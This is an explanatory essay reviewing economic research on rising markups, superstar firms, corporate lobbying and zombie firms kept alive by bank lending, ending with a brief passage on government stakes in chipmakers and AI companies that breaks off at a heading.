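The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more of the inputs it can easily adjust, such as materials and labor. Suppose a firm has sales of $100, spends $60 on these inputs and has an elasticity of 0.85. Using 1 percent more of them costs $0.60 and produces 0.85 percent more output, worth $0.85 at the firm's current price. Its price is therefore about 1.42 times its marginal cost (0.85 ÷ 0.60), a markup of about 42 percent.

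In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) used this method to estimate that the average markup among listed US companies rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median markup did not change. The average rose because firms that already had high markups raised them further, and because sales shifted toward those firms. Average profits also rose, which suggests that the higher markups did more than cover extra overhead. De Loecker and colleagues interpret these findings as growing market power.

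The estimate depends on which firms are in the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title as the article it criticizes, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the original code and found that it dropped 27 percent of the available observations under two restrictions that the article did not mention. The restriction that mattered removed firms that do not report selling and administrative expenses separately, among them Ford, Delta and UPS. These firms have lower markups than the rest, and the gap widens over time, so leaving them out makes the average markup rise faster.

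With those firms restored and finance excluded, the average markup rises from just under 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent in 2016. With finance included, it still reaches roughly the original level, but Benkard and colleagues attribute that to the database, which counts a bank's interest income as sales and usually leaves its interest payments out of costs. This method gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 2,130 percent in 2016.

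De Loecker and colleagues replied in 2025 that outliers in drug manufacturing drove the new results. Benkard and colleagues answer that the reply removed only the drug manufacturers with low markups, and that removing all of them makes little difference. If that is accurate, outliers in drug manufacturing don't explain the new results. A better defense of the original sample might be that firms without a separate line for administrative expenses include some of their overhead in production costs, which would make their markups look too low. Benkard and colleagues say they found no systematic problem with these firms' data, but they also found that such firms report higher production costs, which is consistent with this explanation.

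Both versions show sales moving to firms with high markups and the highest markups rising, though the rise in the top tenth is about half as large with the missing firms included. In the original study, existing firms raising their own markups accounted for a third of the overall increase, but in the full sample without finance, existing firms' markups fell. So the typical firm did not gain pricing power, and the remaining rise comes from changes in which firms make the sales.

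Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon believe that competition has weakened, but they had already warned about the cost figures in *From Good to Bad Concentration* (2019). Google's reported cost of revenue, for example, includes data centers, which are a long-term investment rather than an input it adjusts from month to month. The company also has some discretion over where it records an expense.

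De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, defend the broader claim by pointing out that profit rates and stock market values have risen along with markups, in the United States and elsewhere. Some of this evidence does not depend on the disputed sample. According to Philippon's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* (2019), after-tax corporate profits rose from an average of 7 percent of value added between 1970 and 2002 to 10 percent afterward, though lower corporate taxes would also raise that share.

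### Better firms, or firms that are harder to dislodge?

A firm's markup can rise while its customers get a better deal. If a firm cuts its marginal cost from $80 to $60 and its price from $100 to $90, its markup doubles from 25 to 50 percent. Autor, Dorn and colleagues describe roughly this pattern in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They argue that new technology and global trade have made it easier for customers to find the best supplier, so the most productive firms in each industry, the "superstars", take a growing share of sales.

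Autor and colleagues tested this through the labor share, the part of a firm's output that goes to its workers. Superstar firms have a low labor share because they earn a lot per worker. Suppose one firm pays out 70 percent of its value added in wages and another firm of the same size pays out 50 percent, so the average is 60 percent. If the second firm grows to 70 percent of the market, the average falls to 56 percent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays out. In US census data going back to 1982, Autor and colleagues found that the labor share fell mainly because sales moved to firms with lower labor shares, and that it fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. They found similar patterns in other countries.

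But a firm that overcharges its customers also has a low labor share, so the same numbers would appear if sales had moved to firms with captive customers. The stronger evidence for superstars is that concentration rose most in industries with faster technological progress, which we would not expect of firms sheltered from competition.

Covarrubias and colleagues think both accounts are right, for different periods. In the 1990s, they find, concentration came with tougher price competition, more investment in things like software, and rising productivity at the leading firms. After 2000 it came with higher prices, lower investment and slower productivity growth, and the leaders became harder to displace. Their approach is useful because it looks for evidence that the two explanations predict differently:

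| Evidence | If leaders win by being better | If leaders are sheltered |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, compared with other industries | Fall | Rise |
| Productivity growth | Faster | Slower |
| Investment by leaders | High | Low relative to profit |
| New firms where profits are high | Arrive | Stay away |
| Ranking of the top firms | Changes when a better firm appears | Stays the same |

Investment data are consistent with firms being sheltered from competition. Philippon writes that US firms used to reinvest about 30 cents of each dollar of profit and now reinvest 20. The productivity evidence is weaker than it looks, because growth slowed in most rich countries in the 2000s, including those where concentration changed little. The slowdown could also be a cause of entrenchment as well as a result, since leading firms are safer when there is little innovation.

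Researchers also disagree about whether concentration has risen in the markets that customers actually face. Suppose ten towns each have one independent shop, and a national chain opens a branch in every town and takes half of the sales. The largest firm's national share rises from 10 to 50 percent, but each town now has two shops instead of one. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024) point to research that defines markets by what customers treat as substitutes and finds that concentration is lower or declining. ITIF, a think tank openly skeptical of the case for tougher antitrust policy, adds in *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) that counting imports lowers measured concentration further.

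Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed studies that follow single industries over long periods. Researchers can measure prices and costs much more carefully in such studies than from company accounts. The studies found that technology mattered a great deal, and they did not identify weak antitrust enforcement as a cause of greater market power. They are some of the best evidence on the skeptical side, although they cover only the industries that researchers have chosen to study.

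Baker and Scott Morton replied to both reviews. They accept that rising markups may be partly benign, but argue that several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, all indicate growing market power. Their argument is reasonable, but weaker now that the best-known estimate has shrunk so much. The critics are also not entirely independent of one another, since Miller and Yurukoglu both worked on the comment that reduced that estimate.

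### How much survival does market power explain?

How much inefficiency a firm could survive depends heavily on which of the disputed markup estimates is right. If the average markup rose from 21 to 61 percent, a firm with unchanged prices and overhead could let its marginal costs rise by a third and still have the margin of a typical firm in 1980. If it rose from 30 to 35 percent, costs could rise by only about 4 percent. The smaller estimate is better supported, so growing market power probably explains little of why the typical large firm survives. It could explain much more at the minority of firms whose markups are very high.

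This argument is about the change since 1980. Firms may have had plenty of market power all along, and a markup of 30 percent leaves room for waste unless overhead uses it up. Research on markups can't settle whether that protects them, because it doesn't track which firms close. Foster and colleagues track closures and find a large effect of demand, but this is best read as an upper limit on what market power contributes, since it also includes quality, location and an honestly earned reputation. Their plants also mostly make simple goods for local buyers, unlike the global companies at the center of the dispute.

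Market power also protects a firm's profits in a particular product more reliably than it protects the firm. Nokia sold about four in ten of the world's mobile phones in 2008. Its brand and scale could protect it from a slightly better phone, but not from the smartphone. It sold its handset business in 2014, and the company still exists because it also made network equipment.

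## Does lobbying help weak or lagging firms hold their place?

A firm that is losing to a better rival can try to improve, or it can lobby the government to change the rules in its favor. US law requires organizations to report their federal lobbying spending, so researchers can track it firm by firm. There is fairly good evidence that American firms lobby more when they fall behind, but hardly anyone has tested whether the lobbying keeps them in business.

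### What lobbying can buy besides a rescue

Some banks lobbied for emergency public capital in 2008, but most lobbying has more ordinary aims, such as a rule that is harder on newcomers than on established firms. Suppose a new safety rule would cost every firm in an industry $2 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of sales for a firm that sells $1 billion a year and 20 percent for a newcomer that sells $10 million. If the rule keeps out a rival that would have taken $5 million of the large firm's annual profits, the large firm gains $3 million a year overall. The rule may still make the product safer, so the large firm's support doesn't show that the rule is bad.

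Firms also lobby for tax relief. *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012), by the consultancy Sonecon, cites a 2009 study in which each extra dollar of lobbying was associated with $6 to $20 of new tax benefits. Lobbying probably did not cause all of those benefits, since firms with more tax at stake have more reason to lobby. Firms lobby for government contracts too. Ağca and Igan (2023) found that firms that lobbied received larger defense contracts, and Grotteria (2023), in *Follow the Money*, argues that lobbying for contracts creates a risk that reduces investment in research and development.

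Tariffs and other trade barriers matter most to industries in decline. US steel producers spent $4.8 million on federal lobbying in 2000 and $12.2 million in 2018, while making about the same amount of steel, according to *Lobbying Behind the Frontier* (Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi, 2021). Firms may also want lighter enforcement. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) cites studies by Correia and Lambert which suggest that well-connected firms tend to avoid enforcement.

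### Few firms lobby, and they rarely stop

Federal lobbying spending in the United States passed $5 billion for the first time in 2025. *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* (Sullivan and Ngo, 2026) cites an OpenSecrets total of $5.08 billion, up 11 percent from 2024 after inflation. Bloomberg Government counted about $5.3 billion and reported that filings on trade rose 42 percent in a year when new tariffs alarmed many companies. Both totals leave out spending on people who work to influence policy without registering as lobbyists. The Richmond Fed cites estimates that put the full amount for 2014 closer to $9 billion, compared with the official $3.2 billion.

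Most firms spend nothing on lobbying. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10 percent lobbied in at least one of those years. Those firms had about four times the sales of the others. The median lobbying firm spent $164,000 a year, which most listed companies could afford. But mostly the same firms lobbied from year to year. A firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next, and firms that had lobbied the year before accounted for 96 percent of all lobbying spending in a typical year.

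Kerr and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the cost of starting to lobby. A firm new to lobbying has to find the right lobbyists, teach them its business and get to know the lawmakers who matter. Suppose that costs $400,000, and that lobbying then costs $150,000 a year and brings in $200,000. A firm that has already paid the starting cost will carry on, because it gains $50,000 a year. A firm that has never lobbied would need eight years to recover the starting cost, so it stays out, even though the issue is worth as much to it. They estimate that, after allowing for differences between firms, having lobbied the previous year raises a firm's chance of lobbying this year by 44 to 65 percentage points.

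They tested the idea on a change in immigration law. In 2004 the limit on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers, fell sharply because an earlier law had expired. Firms that already lobbied on other subjects began lobbying on immigration. The change did not lead other firms to start lobbying, even those that relied heavily on the visas.

A declining company that has had a Washington office for twenty years can therefore defend itself much more cheaply than the young company overtaking it, because it already knows whom to call, even if their arguments are equally good. Like many small firms, the young company can join a trade association, but it then has to share control of the agenda with its competitors.

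### Do firms lobby more when they fall behind?

Bombardini and colleagues tested this with the surge in Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They combined lobbying records for 1999 to 2017 with the accounts of 3,212 listed US firms in 241 industries. Of these firms, 1,142 lobbied at least once. They examined whether a firm's lobbying grew faster when Chinese imports into its industry grew faster.

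Simply comparing imports with lobbying could mislead, because imports also rise when Americans want more of a product, and domestic firms may then have more money to spend on lobbyists. The researchers therefore used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict how much US imports would have grown for reasons unrelated to American demand. On this measure, the average rise in imports increased a firm's lobbying by about 31 percent over each period of three or four years.

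They next split the firms in each industry at the average, using sales, employment, research spending, sales per employee and research spending per employee in separate tests. A sixth test compared firms that had filed a patent application with firms that had not. In every test, only the weaker group lobbied more as imports rose. In the splits by sales and research spending, their coefficients imply that the average rise in imports increased the weaker group's lobbying by roughly 64 to 120 percent. The stronger group showed no reliable change.

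The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that a firm far behind the leaders would find it very expensive to design a product that Chinese factories can't copy, and lobbying is cheaper. The second is that *free-riding*, where each firm hopes another will pay for something that benefits them all, is less of a problem when fewer firms remain. Suppose a tariff would be worth $10 million to an industry of 20 equal firms, and a campaign to win it would cost $1 million. Each firm would gain only $500,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone. Now suppose imports drive the worst firms out of business and the best ones move to other products, leaving eight. A tariff worth the same in total would bring each of them $1.25 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign if it had to.

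The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The researchers replaced zero spending with 1 so they could take logarithms. If that means one dollar, a firm that goes from nothing to $100,000 counts as much as about 17 firms that double their spending, so the percentages may depend heavily on a few firms that started or stopped lobbying. Three of the six tests also sort firms by size instead of productivity, and all the firms are listed companies, so a "laggard" here may be a substantial business.

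The study also measures growth in lobbying, so it doesn't show that laggards lobby more than leaders. Kerr and colleagues found that larger firms lobby more, and in Italy the largest firm in a market employs the most politicians. Large, successful firms may lobby heavily all the time, while weaker ones start lobbying or lobby more when imports threaten them.

#### Firms in financial trouble

A firm can also be weak because it is running out of money, whatever its technology. In *Corporate distress and lobbying*, Adelino and Dinç (2014) studied non-financial firms after the 2008 crisis, as Congress prepared the stimulus program it passed in February 2009. They measured distress by the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a firm's default. Firms that the market considered riskier lobbied more, and firms that spent more on lobbying were more likely to receive stimulus money.

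The first finding is hard to explain as successful firms spending spare cash, because these firms were short of cash. The second could have an innocent explanation, because industries such as construction were both badly hurt and natural recipients of public works money. The evidence leaves out very small firms because hardly anyone trades insurance on their debts. Large firms in trouble may be the ones most likely to turn to the government. *Lobbying for Capital Tax Benefits and Misallocation of Resources* reports that lobbying intensified in 2007–09, mostly because of large firms in industries that depend on outside finance.

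Politics seems to have had less influence on which places got the stimulus money. Boone, Dube and Kaplan (2014), in *The Political Economy of Discretionary Spending*, found that the districts of party leaders and of swing voters in the House got no more of it than those of ordinary members. This is consistent with Adelino and Dinç, because a firm could win money through lobbying wherever it was based. But it is evidence against the idea that powerful politicians simply directed the program to their friends.

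### Does market power pay for political power?

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes how lobbying could make a firm's position permanent. He argues that firms with more market power have both more ability and more need to gain political power. They spend money to gain influence, then use that influence to make more money, a cycle he calls the "Medici vicious circle" after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Firms in very competitive markets are not part of this cycle. According to ProMarket, a blog Zingales helps edit, they are too small for the benefits of lobbying to cover its cost, and they have no extra profits to pay for it.

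Zingales thinks the loop is stronger in some places than in others. A summary by the CFA Institute (2018) lists six factors that affect it, among them the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance law.

Cowgill and colleagues used mergers to test the first half of the loop, from market power to political spending. Their model explains why a merger might increase lobbying even if both firms already lobbied. Suppose two equal firms earn $11.1 million each, and a rule that hampers outside competitors would raise the price customers are willing to pay by $1 a unit. In the simplest version of the model, the rule would raise each firm's profit to $13.4 million, a combined gain of about $4.7 million. A single merged firm would gain more, $5.25 million, because separate firms lose part of the benefit when each produces more to take customers from the other.

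The researchers compared lobbying before and after mergers at US companies from 1999 to 2017. They counted the merging companies as one firm even before they merged, so that combining two budgets would not look like an increase. After the average merger, the combined firm spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months, which is 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms typically spend. The chance that it set up its first in-house lobbying team rose by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Trade associations in the industry also spent more. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

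Companies that merge may lobby more simply because they are more ambitious. The researchers tried to account for this by using economy-wide merger waves, which affect some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to their political plans. They also found little sign that firms increased their lobbying before a merger to get it approved. Lobbying rose more when the merging companies were in the same industry, which fits the market power explanation, since a merger between companies in unrelated industries removes no competitor.

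A 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, which Cowgill and colleagues cite, did not find a strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. This may be compatible with Cowgill and colleagues' result, because if a merger leads both the merged firm and its trade association to spend more, total lobbying rises without necessarily becoming more concentrated. But if market concentration and lobbying strongly reinforced each other, we would expect to see that in a simple comparison of industries too.

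### Does lobbying keep new firms out?

The second half of the loop runs from political influence back to protection. The most relevant evidence is in *The Failure of Free Entry* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019), which covers US industries over 40 years. It uses *Tobin's q*, the value investors put on a firm divided by the value of its assets. If q is 2, investors would pay $2 for each $1 of a firm's assets, so an entrepreneur who could build a similar firm at cost would double their money. New firms should therefore enter industries where q is high.

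Until the late 1990s, more new firms entered industries with a high q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. After that, the link between q and the number of new firms fell to zero. In Gutiérrez and Philippon's analysis, lobbying and regulation explain the change, while technology that makes it more expensive to start a firm, or a need for newcomers to be larger to compete, does not. They also found that regulation is particularly hard on small firms in industries that lobby a lot.

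This is weaker evidence than the merger study. Company accounts leave out much of the value of brands and software, so a software company can have a very high q even if a newcomer would have to spend heavily to build a similar business. It is also unclear whether the lobbying came before the lack of new firms. Firms that are already safe from newcomers have more profits to defend and more money to spend on lobbyists, so industries with few new firms might lobby a lot even if the lobbying achieved nothing. Philippon says "we do not know for sure" on a closely related question, whether rising concentration since 2000 reflects rent-seeking.

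### Why lobbying may matter less than it seems

Spending on lobbying is small compared with what the government controls. Even $5 billion is about 7 cents for every $100 that the federal government spends, before counting the value of regulations and tariffs. If firms could reliably buy favorable policy at this price, they would probably spend far more.

Some published estimates of the return on lobbying look too high to be right. Huneeus and Kim (2019) estimate that 10 percent more lobbying raises a firm's revenue by 3 percent. For a firm with $1 billion in sales and a lobbying budget of $500,000, an extra $50,000 would bring in $30 million of sales. At a profit margin of 10 percent, the firm would earn $60 for each extra dollar it spent. It is hard to believe managers pass up that return year after year. Startup costs can explain why many firms never lobby, but they can't explain why firms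 that already lobby don't double their budgets.

Share prices suggest more modest gains from lobbying. In 2007, after the Jack Abramoff lobbying scandal, Congress tightened the rules on lobbying. If lobbying were very profitable, the shares of firms that did a lot of it should have fallen. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* found no average difference in share-price reactions between lobbying firms and others once it controlled for their other characteristics. Investors may have thought lobbying was worth little, or that the law would not change much.

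Productive firms lobby too. Microsoft spent $58 million on lobbying over nine years, more than any other company in the sample that Kerr and colleagues studied. Much lobbying also consists of telling legislators things they need to know, such as how a proposed rule would affect a factory. In their research review, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi treat paid influence and information as separate explanations and say that nobody has yet measured how much lobbying distorts policy overall. Information can still protect established firms, because a legislator who hears from ten steelmakers and no steel users may honestly conclude that a tariff is a good idea.

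### How close the evidence comes to survival

None of these studies shows that lobbying lowers a firm's chance of closing. Kerr and colleagues kept only companies with complete data for all nine years, so their sample excludes every firm that closed in that time. Huneeus and Kim suggest that policy benefits could help firms survive, but they measure revenue. Bombardini and colleagues measure lobbying rather than its effects, though one of their results hints that it works. The link between imports and lobbying was weaker in the simple comparison than in the one based on other countries' imports, possibly because lobbying had kept some Chinese goods out, but errors in the import data could produce the same pattern.

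Huneeus and Kim estimate that a firm that doubles its lobbying increases its revenue by about 23 percent. If its workforce grew by the same proportion, and size protected it as much as it seems to protect Italian firms, its chance of closing would fall by about 8 percent, roughly the same reduction as for an Italian firm that employs a local politician. The revenue estimate looks too high, so the true effect of lobbying through growth is probably smaller. This rough calculation also leaves out any single favor that saves a firm outright, such as a well-timed tariff.

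Even a large government favor can fail to save a struggling firm. The US steel industry won tariffs of up to 30 percent in March 2002, but Bethlehem Steel, once the country's second-largest producer, was already bankrupt and sold its plants to a competitor in 2003.

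## What does keeping weak firms alive cost the economy?

Bethlehem Steel closed despite the tariffs, but many similarly weak firms stay open because lenders keep lending to them. Economists call a company a *zombie firm* if its profits have failed for years to cover its interest payments and it survives on cheap or renewed credit. Its lenders bear the direct cost. Economists disagree about whether it also holds back healthy firms.

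### How a weak firm can crowd out better ones

Suppose ten factories each make the same number of chairs, and a chair sells for $100. Seven of the factories spend $90 to make a chair and the other three spend $110. Each closure raises the price by $2, and each new factory lowers it by $2. A new factory could make a chair for $85, but it would need a price of at least $103 to recover the cost of building the factory.

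If the three weak factories close, the price rises to $106. One newcomer then enters, which lowers the price to $104. A second stays out because its entry would lower the price to $102. The average chair then costs $89.40 to make. If banks keep the three factories open, the price stays at $100, nobody enters, and the average chair costs $96 to make. The seven good factories earn $10 on each chair instead of $14, so they have less to invest. Customers pay $4 less per chair, but the banks lose $10 on every chair the weak factories make, and taxpayers may have to cover that loss.

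*Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) models an economy in which banks keep weak firms, called zombies, alive. In the model, zombies hold on to workers, which raises wages for other firms. In an ordinary slump, weak firms close and fewer new ones open. When banks prevent the closures, even fewer new firms open, and some surviving firms are less productive than the ones that never open.

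### Japan after the crash

Japanese share prices fell by about 60 percent within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Land secured many loans, so banks were left with borrowers who could not repay. International rules set a minimum level of capital for banks, and writing off a bad loan reduces a bank's capital.

Banks usually had to hold reserves worth 70 percent of a loan classed as "at risk", but at most 15 percent if they restructured it, for example by cutting the interest. Officials mostly tolerated such restructuring, and sometimes urged banks to lend more to small firms. Some banks also gambled that their borrowers would recover or that the government would rescue them.

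Banks and borrowers had little reason to admit that a loan was a favor, so Caballero and colleagues inferred it from interest payments. For each listed firm, they calculated the least interest it could plausibly have paid, using the prime rate (the rate banks charge their best borrowers) for bank loans and very low rates for bonds. A firm that paid less than this counted as a zombie. With ¥10 billion of short-term loans and a prime rate of 2 percent, the minimum would be ¥200 million, so a firm that paid ¥120 million would qualify. They did not use profits to identify zombies, because industries full of zombies would then have looked weak by definition.

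By this measure, zombies were between 5 and 15 percent of listed firms until 1993 and more than 25 percent in every year after 1994. They held a smaller share of assets, about 15 percent in the later years. That share rose from about 4 to 20 percent in construction, but only from 3 to 10 percent in manufacturing, where foreign competition made weak firms more expensive to protect.

Healthy firms invested and hired less when zombies held more of their industry's assets. A rise of 10 percentage points in the zombies' share was associated with a fall of about 2.3 points in a healthy firm's yearly investment as a percentage of its existing capital, and of 0.7 points in its employment growth. The next table shows what this implies for a typical healthy firm over 1993–2002, compared with a scenario in which Japan's zombie share stayed at its 1981–1992 average.

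| Industry | Investment lost, as % of capital | Cautious estimate | Employment growth lost, in points | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 43 | 17 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Retail | 19 | 7 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Construction | 30 | 12 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Real estate | 28 | 11 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Services | 30 | 12 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

The wholesale figure equals more than three and a half years of normal investment. The cautious estimates count only the harm to healthy firms beyond what zombies in the same industry suffered, since an industry with many zombies may simply have poor prospects. The investment result held up in most of the researchers' checks, but the employment result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for each firm's sales growth.

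### Zombies in other rich countries

*Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, counted zombies among almost 32,000 listed non-financial firms in 14 rich countries. A firm qualified if, for two years, its earnings did not cover its interest payments and its Tobin's q was below its industry's median. The second condition excludes young companies that lose money now but that investors expect to become profitable.

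The share of listed firms that were zombies rose from about 4 percent in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017. It jumped in recessions and only partly fell back afterward. In 2017 it was around 30 percent in Australia and Canada, where many zombies were commodity producers, and about 3 percent in Japan, which had cleaned up its banks by then. The chance that a zombie would leave the market within a year also fell, from about 15 percent in the late 1990s to 5 percent. Banerjee and Hofmann attribute about 17 percent of the increase in zombies to falling interest rates.

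In *The Walking Dead?*, Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot (2018) of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined zombies differently, as old firms with persistent trouble paying interest. They found that the number of zombies and the resources tied up in them had risen since the mid-2000s. Where zombies held more of an industry's capital, the typical healthy firm invested and hired less, and less capital moved to productive firms. The researchers linked this to slower growth in what OECD economies can produce.

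Governments gave huge support to firms during the pandemic, including weak ones. Economic Policy's *The Rise of Corporate Zombies*, a summary of Banerjee and Hofmann's research, has since put the share of zombie firms at more than 17 percent. That is a modest rise from 2017, but it doesn't show how many of these firms survived because of the support. The main estimates of lost productivity use data from 2017 or earlier, so they don't cover the pandemic.

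#### The estimated loss of productivity growth

Banerjee and Hofmann estimate that when the share of a country's assets held by zombie firms rises by one percentage point, yearly productivity growth eventually falls by about 0.1 points. They calculate that the roughly 10-point increase in zombies since the late 1980s may have lowered productivity growth by one point, or half of the slowdown over that period.

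This calculation overstates the loss. The 10 points are the rise in zombies' share of all firms, but the estimate of 0.1 is for their share of assets, which was only 6 percent in 2017. Even if zombies had held no assets in the 1980s, the loss would be at most 0.6 points, or three-tenths of the slowdown. The 0.1 is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost zero to 0.2.

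### Why the usual test can mislead

Most of these studies test whether healthy firms do worse relative to zombies where zombies are more common. Comparing the two groups is meant to remove the effect of a slump, which creates zombies and hurts healthy firms at the same time. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020) showed in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* that it generally doesn't, even if the slump hits both groups equally.

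Suppose firms' returns on assets in an industry form a bell curve around 5 percent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a researcher calls every firm below 3 percent a zombie. A slump then lowers every firm's return by one point, without any firm harming another.

| | Before the slump | After the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, all firms | 5.00% | 4.00% |
| Share of firms classed as zombies | 2.3% | 15.9% |
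| Average return, healthy firms | 5.06% | 4.29% |
| Average return, zombies | 2.63% | 2.47% |
| Gap between the two groups | 2.43 points | 1.81 points |

The zombies' average barely falls because many better firms now count as zombies. The healthy group's average falls much more. A researcher would see more zombies and a smaller lead for healthy firms, and conclude that the zombies had harmed the healthy firms.

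The test overstates the harm when firms' growth rates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve and fewer than half of firms are zombies. Schivardi and colleagues show that employment growth among Italian firms is close to this shape, and that the whole curve shifted downward during the crisis. With some other shapes, the test would understate the harm.

They also ran the usual test on Italian firms for 2008–2013 and got estimates about as large as those in earlier studies. When they replaced the zombie share with a measure of banks' willingness to lend to zombies, which should depend much less on how local firms were doing, they found no evidence of harm to healthy firms.

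This criticism applies less to the Japanese study, which identified zombies by their low interest rates rather than by poor performance. But banks have more reason to subsidize borrowers when many are in trouble, so a slump could still produce both the zombies and the weak investment. The cautious estimates are the most vulnerable because they rest entirely on comparing the two groups. In Japan, the productivity gap between healthy firms and zombies widened where zombies were common, whereas the statistical error would usually narrow it. However, this result disappeared when Caballero and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between firms.

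### Recovery, and closing firms in a slump

A zombie may also be worth saving. About 60 percent of the zombies in Banerjee and Hofmann's data recovered, and only about 25 percent left the market. However, a firm could count as recovered by having a high enough Tobin's q for two years, even if it still could not cover its interest. Recovered firms were also less productive than firms that had never been zombies. By 2017, about 17 percent of recovered firms became zombies again within a year, compared with about 3 percent of firms that had never been zombies.

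Peek and Chakraborty report in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* that some of the Japanese firms the interest test identified were short of money but well run. A loan that lets such a firm buy better equipment is not a waste of credit, even at a low interest rate.

Closing a weak firm can also do harm if it happens at the wrong time, such as during a recession. Its laid-off workers spend less in local shops, and its suppliers and customers may take months to find replacements. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020) report that lending to the weakest Italian firms in the recession limited both kinds of damage. Caballero and colleagues think that in Japan the gains from letting zombie firms close could have paid for very generous help to the workers who lost their jobs. They did not estimate whether those gains would have outweighed the harm from unemployment.

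These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the benefit of keeping weak firms alive shrinks as an economy recovers, while the cost accumulates. Two years of support in a deep recession may be sensible, but Japan's support lasted more than a decade, and the median zombie firm in the 14-country data remained a zombie for seven years.

### Which estimates survive

There is strong evidence that weak banks keep weak firms open. Peek and Rosengren (2005) found that Japanese banks often increased lending to poorly performing firms, especially when the bank was weak or belonged to the same business group. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2017), in *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis*, used records of almost every bank loan to Italian firms and found that banks short of capital were less likely to cut credit to firms that weren't viable. As a result, nonviable firms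 failed less often and healthy firms failed more often, although the effect on healthy firms' growth was negligible.

Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo's study of Portugal avoids the statistical problem better than most because it uses an unexpected rule change. In 2011 the European Banking Authority raised capital requirements for some banks and not others. The affected banks shifted credit toward distressed firms whose loan losses they had understated. The researchers estimate that the resulting misallocation of labor and capital accounts for about a fifth of the fall in Portuguese productivity in 2012. That is a serious loss, but the estimate comes from one country in a severe crisis.

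*Zombies at Large?* covers 17 rich economies over 150 years and finds that recessions were deeper and longer where renegotiating business debts was costly. It relies on differences in countries' legal traditions, which are much older than the recessions, so the recessions can't have caused them.

Zombies have a direct cost even without spillovers. In 2017 they employed about 5 percent of listed firms' workers and produced, on average, about half as much per dollar of wages as other firms. If those workers had moved to other firms and become as productive as the people already there, listed firms' output would have been roughly 2.5 percent higher. This would be a one-time rise in the level of output, not a yearly addition to growth. The estimate assumes that everyone finds a job, and it leaves out unlisted firms, where zombies may be more common. For comparison, the Italian study of political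 ties estimated that those ties had a net cost of 1.8 percent of output, with a wide margin of error.

The firms that survive may not be the most efficient. In Banerjee and Hofmann's data, the zombies that left the market were on average more productive than those that stayed, but also more heavily indebted. Some of those exits were takeovers, and buyers probably prefer the better firms, so this does not prove that the wrong firms closed. But Caballero and colleagues cite two studies which found that in many Japanese industries the firms that exited were also more productive than the survivors.

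### Are the zombies large firms?

Most zombie firms are not large. In 2017, zombies were 15 percent of listed firms in the 14 countries but held 6 percent of assets and 8 percent of physical capital. The average healthy firm had about three times the assets of the average zombie. Among listed firms with sales below $50 million, zombies held around 40 percent of assets and debt. Large firms are therefore under-represented among zombies by number and by capital, and probably by debt too, since zombies owe only slightly more relative to their assets than other firms do.

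Size also did little to protect listed firms from exit once Banerjee and Hofmann controlled for productivity, profit, borrowing and Tobin's q. The effect of size was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while being a zombie raised the hazard of exit by about 13 percent. Size mattered much more in the study of Italian politicians, but that study did not control for firms' finances and most of its firms were tiny, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that large firms are safer partly because their finances are better.

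Large firms may have played a bigger part in Japan's zombie problem. When Caballero and colleagues excluded every firm with investment-grade bonds, most of which come from large companies, the zombies' share of assets in 2002 fell from 15 to about 11 percent. The zombies this removed could have been healthy companies that borrowed cheaply, or large companies whose lenders were protecting them.

The usual definition of a zombie firm can also miss a large firm because it is protected. Suppose a company owes $2 billion and earns $95 million a year before interest. At 5 percent it would pay $100 million in interest and could soon count as a zombie. If its lenders expect a rescue and charge 0.4 percentage points less, it pays $92 million, which its earnings cover. A firm with enough market power can also pass the test by raising its prices. The zombie studies therefore measure the cost of weak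 firms that lenders keep open, most of them small, and provide little evidence on the cost of large firms whose protection raises their profits.

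## Are AI companies already gaining this kind of protection?

AI companies, the businesses that people run to develop and sell AI, are too new for survival studies like those of banks or Italian firms. The evidence so far consists of government decisions and market prices. By early December 2026, the US government owned part of several chipmakers, and Congress had passed a bill to speed up construction of the data centers that AI runs on. But no government appears to have rescued a failing AI company.

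### Government shares in chip and AI companies

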